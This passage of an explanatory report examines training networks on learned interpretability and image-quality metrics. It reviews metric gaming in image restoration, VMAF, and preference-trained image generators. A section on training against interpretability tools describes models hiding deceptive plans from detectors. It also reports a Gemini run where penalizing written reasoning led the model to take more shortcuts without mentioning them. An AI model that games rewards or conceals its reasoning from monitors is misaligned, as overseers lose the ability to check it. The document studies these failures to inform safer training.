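A small τ gives an accurate copy of the MIS that is hard to train on. Raising τ gives useful gradients, but the score then depends heavily on photographs people would never see in the quiz. For example, three photographs might have activations of 4, 3 and 1 and similarities to the query of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. With τ = 1, the gradient for the second photograph is about 0.08, which is enough to push it up the ranking. With τ = 0.1, almost all the weight is on the first photograph, as it would be in a strict selection of the top one, and the gradient for the second drops to about 0.0002.

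A training step typically uses a few hundred images, while computing the MIS requires ranking about 1.28 million. With 256 images per step, only about one step in 25 would include any of a given unit's top 200. The engineer would also have to store a list of explanation images for each unit and refresh it as the network changes. At 400 images for each of GoogLeNet's seven thousand units, the lists would have 2.8 million entries, more than twice the number of images in the dataset, so each step could probably cover only a few units.

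Refreshing the lists need not take much extra computation, because training already runs every photograph through the network once per epoch and the program could record the activations then. But the weights change during the epoch, so the lists would always be somewhat out of date. Until the next refresh, a photograph that is not on a unit's list could rise to the top of that unit's ranking without affecting the loss.

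Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained with MonoScore, which avoids the main difficulty. It uses the activations themselves instead of a ranking, so it changes smoothly with the network's weights.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2020) dealt with a similar obstacle for networks that make predictions from tabular data. Programs such as LIME explain a single prediction with a linear formula that approximates the network on similar inputs. The explanation is faithful if the average squared difference between the formula's outputs and the network's is small. Plumb and colleagues wanted to add this error to the training loss, but running LIME at every step might have been too slow, and its output might not have had a gradient. Instead, they sampled points around each training example, fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs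 there, and added the error of that fit to the loss.

They then measured the result on test data with LIME itself and with another explanation program, MAPLE. Explanation error fell by at least 25%, and often by more than half. In this comparison, they report prediction accuracy for seven regression datasets. It improved on three and was similar on the rest. In a user study, participants who had to use explanations to change a model's prediction found this easier with the specially trained model and preferred it.

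This is good evidence that gradient training on an interpretability term can help people. But fidelity is a property of the network itself. If the formula matches the network's outputs for similar inputs, it describes the network there. The MIS is a prediction about people, so it can be wrong about a network even when it is calculated correctly. Plumb and colleagues trained on a substitute and reported the original measure. An engineer could likewise train on a smooth version of the MIS and report the original. That would expose gains that exist only in the smooth version, but not errors that both versions share.

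### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some AI safety researchers object to any training on the output of an interpretability tool. They mostly have in mind tools meant to detect something bad, such as a plan to deceive the user. If training penalizes a model whenever the tool detects such a plan, the model may stop forming the plan, or it may form it in a way that the tool misses. Training favors whichever change is easier to reach, and the tool gives the same reassuring result in both cases, so the engineers may lose their means of checking. The AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz made this argument in 2022 and 2025, respectively.

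*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by more than half, but the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the case as a reason it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

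*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an early 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, defends some training of this kind but accepts that naive versions fail. For example, if the training data teach a concept and an engineer blocks the internal direction that represents it, the network eventually learns to represent it another way. The essay recommends "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients). It says engineers should use interpretability to find out what each piece of data would teach a model, and then choose what the model learns from it.

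Goodfire's main evidence is an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that read a property from a model's internal activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels by checking claims with web search. When a probe flagged a claim by the open model Gemma 3 12B, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored the retraction or correction, and these scores formed part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the same text, not those of the model being trained.

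The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those points came from the model making fewer false claims. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it made what followed more accurate, which contributed 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. The 58% reduction also depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same flagging and insertion but no training, so training accounts for only part of the result.

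More important for the dispute, the model does not seem to have learned to fool the probes. The reduction was measured with Gemini, not the probes. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become more cautious. The reward probes also worked equally well on the trained model's activations. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini and web search.

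Gemini also provided the labels for the probes, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini and the probes share, although the researchers checked samples by hand. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization might still lead to evasion.

Some of the same researchers have since compared ways of using such signals. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a reward with a concept score subtracted from it,

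new reward = old reward − λ × concept score,

and three alternatives that leave the reward alone. An engineer can filter the training data, shift the model's activations during training, or add a prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior, so that the model learns to link the behavior to the prompt. To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues deliberately taught a language model traits such as overconfidence by altering 5% of its training examples. The methods substantially reduced the traits in the model's responses, though filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits that affect a whole response. Filtering has the advantage that the scoring is over before training starts, so training cannot change the activations behind the score.

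A position between the two sides accepts the warning but holds that it applies only to some designs. The argument draws on human compassion: people feel good when they believe a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's rewards must depend in some way on the content of its beliefs. On this view, the arrangement works because rewards change what people want, while evidence changes what they believe. An AI system with the same separation would have no gradient that directly distorts the beliefs the tool reads. The protection is incomplete, because a deceptive plan that escapes the tool by chance would still earn a reward and become more common. Current language models also do not separate beliefs from desires in this way.

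These cases suggest checking whether training can change what the tool reads. In Goodfire's experiment, the model being trained could affect its reward only through the text it wrote, because the probes read a frozen copy. In Google's accident, the penalty acted on the same text that people would read to monitor the model. Training on the MIS is closer to the accident. DreamSim would stay fixed, but the activations that rank the photographs come from the network being trained, so every update can change them. Reading a frozen copy would not help, because the units that need to improve are in the network being trained.

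As in the invented case, the danger with an image classifier is that the interpretability score rises while the units stay as mixed as before. This is a more ordinary problem than deception, since the classifier has no deceptive plan to hide.

Goodfire's other proposal, to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another, would apply better here. The training tools have to be fast, but the tests can be slow and thorough because they run only once, before release. Goodfire concedes that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together. MonoScore would therefore be a poor test of a network trained on the MIS, since both depend on how similar a unit's most activating images are. The clicking and description tasks of Colin and colleagues would be better tests, because participants have to locate or name what a unit responds to.

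## What happened when image quality metrics were used as training objectives

Researchers have trained networks on image quality metrics and then asked people to judge the resulting pictures. In some experiments, the metric scores improved while the pictures got worse. In others, people preferred the pictures from networks trained on metrics fitted to human judgments, as DreamSim was.

### Five metrics

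All five metrics below are full-reference metrics, which compare an image with an undistorted original. No-reference metrics rate an image on its own.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the corresponding pixel values of two images. It doesn't account for human vision, so shifting a detailed picture by one pixel can produce a large error even though nobody would notice the shift.

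SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in small patches by brightness, contrast and structure (the pattern of light and dark). Its inventors designed the formula by hand rather than fitting it to ratings. A common version, MS-SSIM, makes the comparison at several image sizes.

LPIPS compares two images by running both through VGG, a network trained to recognize objects, and measuring the distance between their activations. The distance weights each part of the network by an amount learned from human judgments of image patches.

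DISTS also compares VGG activations, but it tolerates differences in texture, such as one patch of grass in place of another. For each channel, it computes

texture similarity = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)

structure similarity = (2σₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂),

where μₓ and μᵧ are the channel's average activations for the two images, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, σₓᵧ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Two patches of grass can have the same average activation even if every blade is in a different place. The DISTS distance is one minus a weighted sum of these similarities, with weights fitted to human ratings.

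VMAF is Netflix's video quality metric. It combines several simpler metrics into a score, normally from 0 to 100, using a regression fitted to viewers' ratings. LPIPS and DISTS are also fitted to human judgments, but MAE and SSIM are not.

### Recovering a picture from its score

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, began with a simple test of 17 metrics. They took an original image x and a starting image, which was either random noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of x. A program then changed the pixels of the starting image step by step to find

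y* = the image y that minimizes D(x, y),

where D is the distance according to the metric. If the metric is suitable for optimization, the program should end up at the original.

All 17 metrics gave the final image a much better score than the starting image. MS-SSIM, DISTS and two others recovered the original. With many of the others, the final image looked worse than the starting image, even when the starting image was a JPEG copy already close to the original.

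Ding and colleagues attribute the failures to metrics that discard information, so many different images get the same score as the original. GMSD, for example, calculates how similar the two images' edge strengths are at each pixel and uses the standard deviation of those similarities as the distance. If a distortion lowers the similarity to 0.5 at every pixel, the standard deviation is zero, the same as for a perfect copy. The MIS also leaves out most of a unit's ranking.

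### Eleven metrics and four tasks

For the main study, Ding and colleagues dropped the metrics that had done worst in the recovery test and those that closely resembled another metric. They used each of the remaining 11 to train one network for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing motion blur, enlarging an image to four times its width and height (super-resolution), and compressing it to at most a quarter of a bit per pixel. Each of the 44 networks trained first on MAE and then on its assigned metric. The compression networks include a rounding step that, like the ranking in the MIS, has no useful gradient, so Ding and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation during training.

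To check that the training had worked, they scored every network with every metric. A network trained on a metric should score better on it than the other networks for the same task, and 43 of the 44 did. The exception was a deblurring network trained on MAE, which came second on MAE.

They then showed 25 people pairs of processed images, with the original between them, and asked which of the two looked better. The 4,400 pairs covered all combinations of metrics, tasks and 20 test photographs, and at least five people judged each pair. From these choices they estimated a quality value μ for each metric, using the Bradley–Terry model:

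probability that people prefer metric i's image to metric j's = e^μᵢ / (e^μᵢ + e^μⱼ).

The human ranking differed greatly from how the metrics rank on rating datasets. MAE, the simplest of the 11, beat many metrics that predict ratings well. MS-SSIM predicts ratings far better than MAE, but its advantage as an objective was not statistically significant on any task. On three of the four tasks, people preferred images from the networks trained with LPIPS to those from the networks trained with VSI, a metric that gives more weight to the eye-catching parts of an image. Yet VSI has a rank correlation of 0.90 with human ratings on TID2013, a standard set of 3,000 distorted images, compared with 0.67 for LPIPS.

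For deblurring, super-resolution and compression, people in the study preferred images from networks trained on LPIPS or DISTS to those from networks trained on any other metric, including MAE and MS-SSIM. LPIPS and DISTS did about equally well, except that DISTS was significantly better for super-resolution. MAE and MS-SSIM did better than LPIPS and DISTS only for removing noise.

Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. Deblurring, super-resolution and compression require a network to fill in detail missing from the input, and both LPIPS and DISTS represent fine texture explicitly. Denoising requires a network to separate detail from noise, and the networks trained with LPIPS and DISTS sometimes left noise in smooth areas as if it were texture.

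The researchers had designed DISTS themselves, but the participants did not know which metric had produced which image, and LPIPS, which other people designed, did nearly as well. The results show that optimizing a network against a function fitted to human judgment can make its output look better to people. But the setting was favorable, because the networks started from a reasonable solution found with MAE and the original image was available as a reference throughout training.

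The same data also show how well each metric's scores match human judgments of networks that had been optimized for a metric. For each task, Ding and colleagues ranked the 11 networks by their scores on each metric and compared that ranking with the human ranking.

| Metric used as judge | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
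| DISTS | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| The other nine | 0.09 to 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.60 | 0.02 to 0.46 | 0.02 to 0.46 |

Each ranking has only 11 networks, so a correlation below roughly 0.6 could plausibly be due to chance, and none of the other nine metrics reaches that level on any task. This must be partly because each metric was used to train one of the 11 networks and nearly always ranked that network first, however its images looked to people. An average MIS would have the same problem if a team used it to compare a network trained on the MIS with ordinary ones.

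### Artifacts and their causes

The networks that did badly had characteristic faults, and Ding and colleagues could usually link each fault to something the metric doesn't measure.

| Visible fault | Metrics | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | MAE, MS-SSIM, NLPD | When many sharp images fit the input, something like their average is the safest output |
| Ringing (ripples beside edges) | FSIM, VSI, GMSD | They depend heavily on the strength of local edges and give little or no weight to brightness and other features |
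| White dots | MAD | Its summary statistics are too simple to describe natural images, so some distortions leave them unchanged |
| Excess contrast | VIF | It normalizes by the statistics of the original image only, so extra contrast in the output is not penalized properly |
| Wrong brightness or color | GMSD, MS-SSIM, NLPD | GMSD discards brightness, and the other two were designed for grayscale images |

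The blur avoids large errors without reproducing the detail. If the blades of grass in a patch could be in any of a thousand positions, an even green is never far off. The ringing and white dots are worse, because the network has added something that was in neither the input nor the original. Ding and colleagues say the dependence on edges creates "shortcuts" that a network can exploit. Ripples can have about the same edge statistics as real detail.

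Standard rating datasets do not include some of these distortions. Their creators added noise, blur and compression to photographs, but had no reason to add the particular dot patterns that MAD misses. A metric's good record on such a dataset therefore does not show how well it detects those patterns. IMI similarly has no data on networks trained on the MIS.

Ding and colleagues still see a use for metrics that discard information. They recommend these metrics for monitoring quality and for adjusting the settings of an image-processing method, as long as the range of possible changes is small and well controlled. This agrees with the case for using the MIS to choose among finished networks.

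### Judging accuracy and usefulness in training

The metrics in the 2020 study differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much a metric's accuracy in assessing image quality affects its usefulness as a training objective. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six metrics that were much more alike, all built on the DISTS formula but with different networks supplying the activations. Five used pre-trained networks, with the formula's weights fitted to KADID-10K, a set of human-rated distorted images. The sixth used a VGG-16 network with random weights and random weights in the formula, so it had not been trained on images or human ratings.

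They measured each metric's accuracy by its average rank correlation with human ratings on four datasets. Then they used each metric to train the super-resolution network SwinIR and scored the output images on a scale from 1 to 100. In one setting they trained on the metric alone, and in the most complete setting they added a pixel error and an adversarial loss. The adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones while SwinIR is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

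| Network inside the metric | Correlation with human ratings | Output quality, metric alone | Output quality, complete loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 62.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 62.53 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 61.11 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.750 | 57.85 | 62.05 |
| CLIP | 0.701 | 42.04 | 60.79 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 57.86 |

For comparison, a network trained on pixel error alone scored 51.98, and the original images scored 64.36.

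When the metric was the only training objective, the random network ranked second in output quality, although it ranked last in judging accuracy. It produced clearly better outputs than ResNet-50 (second in judging accuracy) and CLIP. This may be because even random filters respond differently to different patterns, so an output that matches the original in every filter's response has to look much like it. Across the six metrics, the rank correlation between judging accuracy and output quality is only 0.2.

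Zhang and colleagues say that adding the adversarial loss further weakens the link between a metric's accuracy at predicting human judgments and its usefulness as a training objective. Their averages only partly support this. The five pre-trained metrics end up within two points of one another, so choosing a more accurate one makes little difference. But the random network drops to last place, and with the complete loss the six metrics rank in nearly the same order as they do on accuracy. A metric apparently has to be reasonably accurate to work well with a discriminator, but accuracy beyond that adds little.

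The output scores are also weaker evidence than those of the 2020 study, because they come from four no-reference metrics rather than people. In one setting, with a pixel error added but no discriminator, three of the four metrics ranked the CLIP-based network last or second to last. The fourth, LIQE, ranked it first by a wide margin. LIQE is also built on CLIP, so it and the CLIP-based training metric may miss the same flaws. The study therefore shows that one set of metrics does not predict how another will score the trained networks, and human viewers might have ranked the outputs differently.

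The discriminator has the opposite mismatch, because it works well as a training signal but poorly as a measure of image quality. Ding and colleagues found that its estimates of whether an image is real had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with human ratings on a standard dataset. One advantage in training is that, unlike a fixed metric, it keeps learning from the images the network currently produces.

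### VMAF and the no-enhancement-gain mode

The experiments so far took place in laboratories, but VMAF is a learned metric with commercial consequences. A video encoder that reaches the same VMAF score with less data looks like a better product.

Netflix developed VMAF to predict how viewers would rate films and television shows after compression and resizing. When the company released the code, other developers could tune their software to the metric. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues, 2019) found color and contrast adjustments that increased VMAF and hardly lowered SSIM, and warned that developers could use them to cheat in comparisons of encoders. Developers of encoders, including the open-source libaom, did add settings that optimize for VMAF, apparently to improve quality and not to cheat. *Applicability limitations of differentiable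 full-reference image-quality* (2022) cites the libaom developers' finding that altering the picture before compression reduced the data needed for a given VMAF score by 37.91%. Changing how the encoder allocates its bits, which is compression in the strict sense, saved only 4.69%.

Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a memo from Netflix, explains why altering the picture works so well. One component of VMAF is VIF, the metric behind the excess contrast in the 2020 study. It models the processed picture as the original multiplied by a gain g, plus noise. For a single region it can be written as

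VIF = log₂(1 + g²r / (1 + v)) / log₂(1 + r),

where r is the strength of the original signal and v is the strength of the added noise, both relative to the noise in the viewer's own visual system. An untouched picture has g = 1 and v = 0, so its VIF is 1. Compression removes detail and brings g below 1. But if someone multiplies the contrast by 1.5, then g = 1.5 with no added noise. For r = 3, VIF rises to log₂(7.75) / log₂(4), or about 1.48, as if the altered picture contained more of the original's information than the original does.

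Another component, the detail loss metric, has a rule for recognizing contrast enhancement and can also exceed 1 when that rule applies. Both components give credit for enhancement by design, because a moderate amount can make a picture look better. But according to Li, VMAF also overestimates quality when the enhancement is excessive.

In July 2020 Netflix released a variant called NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It caps g at 1 and similarly limits the detail loss metric. Li compared the two versions on one frame of a test video, without the usual cap of 100 on scores.

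| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast spread by histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed by libaom, ordinary setting | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by libaom, VMAF setting | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The VMAF setting scores almost ten points higher under the old version but almost six points lower under NEG. The memo reports no human ratings of the tuned frame, so the lower NEG score doesn't prove that it looks worse. NEG measures only how much of the original survives compression, and it excludes gains from enhancement, even enhancement that viewers would like.

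The change barely affected VMAF's correlation with viewers' ratings on two standard datasets. Li presents this as a sign that NEG is just as accurate in normal use. The datasets also contain only compression and resizing, so validating VMAF on them could not have revealed its weakness to sharpening filters.

According to the review of earlier work in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality*, simple contrast and sharpening filters no longer raised the NEG score, but a different procedure that included H.264 compression raised both the original VMAF score and the NEG score. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, also note that the encoders with the best VMAF scores in a 2021 comparison were not the ones people rated highest.

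Stronger optimization has worse effects than a filter. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, repeated the recovery test with VMAF, starting from noise. The picture was still visibly poor when the score reached 100. By the time the score stopped rising, at about 305, the picture was noticeably better but still differed from the original. Starting from a compressed copy did not help, and the optimization added new artifacts. VIF on its own did better than the full metric, while the detail loss metric recovered almost nothing. VMAF's regression had therefore combined a fairly sound component with one that fails under optimization. Kuznetsov and colleagues advise against using VMAF as the only training loss.

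In June 2026, Netflix released a new version of VMAF, described in *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026). It adds a measure of distracting artifacts such as blockiness, which the detail loss metric may not be sensitive enough to catch. According to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of the announcement, the new version also covers banding and color artifacts and turns NEG on by default. VMAF is still a widely used learned metric, and its developers keep revising it as users report failures. Viewers can see those failures on a screen. A unit that scores well on a learned interpretability metric but is hard to understand would be harder to notice, because finding it requires testing people.

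### Maximizing predicted quality without an original

Training on the MIS is closer to optimizing a no-reference metric, because there is no perfectly interpretable version of the network to compare against. In *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of optimizing such metrics for photographs with realistic faults such as blur and grain.

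The simplest is to change the pixels to maximize the metric's score. They did this with LIQE, one of the most accurate no-reference metrics. The score went up, but the picture developed obvious distortions of texture and color and looked worse than before. They then added a penalty for moving away from the starting picture:

minimize D₀(x, x₀) − λq(x),

where x₀ is the starting picture, D₀ is the distance from it, q is the predicted quality and λ sets how much the prediction counts. With the best choice of λ, the picture looked no better than the original photograph, although its score was higher. With larger values the distortions returned. The penalty therefore prevented damage without making the optimization useful.

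What did help was to restrict the search to natural-looking pictures. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion turns random noise into an image in a series of steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues used a version of this process that can also run backwards, from a photograph to the noise that would produce it. Their program then adjusted the noise, not the pixels:

minimize D₀(h(z), x₀) − λq(h(z)),

where z is the noise and h is the process that turns it into a picture. Any change now has to pass through a model that has learned what pictures look like, so a pattern of pixels that merely raises the score is much harder to produce. The penalty compares the two pictures only after shrinking them by a factor of 32, which holds the overall colors and layout in place but lets fine detail change. An additional network, ControlNet, also kept the output close to the input photograph.

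They ran this procedure with eight no-reference metrics on 500 photographs and had 25 people compare the results. A metric's accuracy as a judge was again an imperfect guide to how well it worked as an objective, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 between the two. LIQE ranked first in both roles, and NIQE, a hand-designed metric, ranked last in both. But CLIPIQA+, the second-best judge, was only sixth as an objective. LIQE and CLIPIQA+ have similar correlations with human ratings (0.88 and 0.86), yet the published quality values imply that people would prefer the LIQE result about 91% of the time.

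CLIPIQA+ failed mostly by changing the pictures very little, rather than by producing strange artifacts. This does no harm to a good photograph but doesn't improve a bad one. Under a strong constraint, a poor objective may achieve nothing. The researchers suspect that metrics with similar accuracy depend on different cues in the rating datasets, and that some of these cues have little to do with quality.

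The constrained search produced useful results. The researchers built an improved metric, MS-LIQE, from features of the three best objectives, and people preferred its results to those of each predecessor in at least 76% of comparisons. The researchers also used MS-LIQE to refine the output of existing programs for super-resolution, face restoration and brightening dark photographs. In each test, people chose the refined picture over the strongest existing program's output between 77% and 88% of the time. The comparisons used pictures on which the two versions differed most, so the percentages may be higher than they would be for typical photographs.

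It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the metric. The diffusion model and ControlNet can improve a damaged photograph on their own, and the reported ablations removed ControlNet or the penalty, not the metric. But the choice of metric does make a large difference, because the eight sets of results varied widely in quality and only the metric differed between them.

An engineer training on the MIS could easily copy the penalty by keeping the network's outputs or activations close to those of the original network. But for photographs, optimizing with the penalty alone raised the score without visibly improving the images. Visible improvement depended on a generator that had learned from a vast number of pictures what natural images look like, and no comparable model exists for the units of a neural network.

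## What happened when image generators were trained on predicted human preference

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written prompt. Developers often fine-tune these generators to score well on a preference model, a program fitted to people's choices between pictures. This is the closest precedent for training on the MIS, because both change a network's weights to raise the score from a fixed predictor of human judgment, with no ideal output for comparison. Ding and colleagues also trained networks, but they had the original image as a reference. The experiments with no-reference metrics changed individual pictures rather than a network.

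The comparison is still imperfect because a generator can produce any pattern of pixels that raises its score, while training on the MIS can only change which existing photographs represent a unit.

### How preference models work

*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced HPSv2, a widely used preference model. Its training data contain 798,000 choices between pairs of pictures, according to *HPSv3* (2025), which describes its successor. HPSv2 is a version of CLIP, and its score is the similarity CLIP computes between a picture and the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ding and colleagues used to rank metrics, turns the scores of two pictures from the same prompt into a predicted probability that people prefer the first. Fine-tuning adjusted CLIP's later layers to bring these predictions closer to the recorded choices. PickScore is also a version of CLIP fitted to human choices, while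 ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text model.

HPSv2's data include no pictures from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, so a modern generator's pictures already differ from the ones people compared. *HPSv3++* (2026) adds that training a generator against a frozen preference model widens this gap, because the generator's pictures keep changing as it trains.

Developers use a preference model's score to train a generator in two ways. Because the preference model is a neural network, they can compute the gradient of its score and pass it back through the picture into the generator's weights. They can also use reinforcement learning, which needs only the score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier hypothesis that direct gradients make it easier for training to exploit a preference model's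 flaws. Most of the experiments below used reinforcement learning, so if the hypothesis is right, they may understate the risk for a team that puts the MIS in the training loss.

### Different rewards, one shared fault

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, the preference score;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the picture contains the things named in the prompt;
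- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO combined.

They tracked eight measures during training. With HPS as the reward, HPS and the Aesthetic Score (a small network that predicts how attractive a picture is) rose, but the measures of whether the picture matched the prompt fell. With the detector or ORM as the reward, those matching scores rose, while HPS, the Aesthetic Score and a separate quality metric fell. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run, even though it is closely related to HPS. In the run with HPS alone, the measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

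Each reward also produced its own visual style. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and saturated colors. The detector and ORM led to plain scenes with a central object, which is easy to detect. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colors were still oversaturated.

Under every reward, the generators produced pictures with structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards penalized these artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that people had judged free of artifacts and one that had them. A reward earned one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

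| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS's 53% on 202 pairs is indistinguishable from guessing, so HPS does not reliably detect these artifacts. The Aesthetic Score did worse than guessing, so training on it could favor flawed pictures. The detector usually gave both pictures the same score, presumably because a bent racket is still recognizable as a racket.

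Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, in the last row, as a remedy. They prompt an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and use the probability of the answer "no" as an extra reward. They used about 200 example pictures to improve the wording of the question. A program repeatedly collected the model's mistakes, generated revised questions and kept those that best separated clean pictures from flawed ones. The 80% may be too high, since Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the tuning examples.

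They then had GPT-4o rate pictures from the trained generators on a benchmark called WISE. The table shows its ratings for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
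| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

HPS alone made the smaller model's pictures more realistic and the larger model's less so, perhaps because the smaller model had more room to improve. Adding ArtifactReward clearly raised realism in both but somewhat reduced aesthetic quality. No people judged these final pictures, and the other two benchmarks in the study also use fine-tuned AI models as judges. ArtifactReward is a similar model, so it and the judges may miss the same flaws.

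### Small differences, large training signals

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a more sudden failure when they trained the open generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. When they trained on UnifiedReward, a multimodal language model that rates pictures, the pictures instead gradually became unnaturally dark.

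Wang and colleagues trace both failures to a step in the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator makes several pictures for the same prompt, and GRPO gives each an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Pictures from one prompt tend to look alike and get nearly equal scores. If four pictures score 0.310, 0.311, 0.312 and 0.313, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Training therefore responds as strongly to a difference of 0.001, which may be noise or a bias in the preference model, as to one of 0.1. HPSv2's scores are more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, which fits with HPSv2's earlier collapse.

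Their remedy replaces the scores with win rates. A judge model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and a picture's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. This raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight pictures per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

The pictures no longer drifted towards one extreme, and they followed prompts better. On a 600-prompt test graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the generator scored 61.3 before preference training. Training on HPSv2 lowered the score to 58.8. Adding CLIP's original score as a second reward brought it to 61.8 but only partly removed the oversaturation. Training with UnifiedReward gave 63.6, and the pairwise method gave 69.5. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 sampled judgments.

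But this explanation seems incomplete, because win rates go through the same normalization. In the example above, the four win rates would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages would be exactly the same as before. Yet the drift towards darkness largely stopped when Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, without using a new judge. This may be because a ranking limits an outlier's advantage. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above seven nearly equal ones has an advantage of about 2.6 if GRPO uses the scores, but 1.5 if it uses win rates.

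*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of normalization by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. A generator trained to render legible text did nearly as well without the division, scoring 0.92 instead of 0.93. Its pictures averaged 8.32 on HPSv3, which training did not use, compared with 8.11 with the division and 9.70 before training. At least on that task, normalization accounts for only a small part of the drop in HPSv3 score.

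### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original generator:

objective = average score − β × KL(trained generator, original generator).

The KL divergence measures how much the two generators' distributions of pictures differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

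where p₀(x) is the original probability of picture x, r(x) is its score and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two pictures that were equally likely before training, one of which scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1 it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.02 about 150 times. A strong penalty therefore limits the harm when the preference model is wrong about the two pictures, but it equally limits the benefit when the model is right.

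The *GARDO* experiments show both effects. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which is a rule-based reward rather than a preference model. GenEval automatically checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. In the table, variety is the average difference between pictures made from the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval (the reward) | HPSv3 | Variety |
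|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
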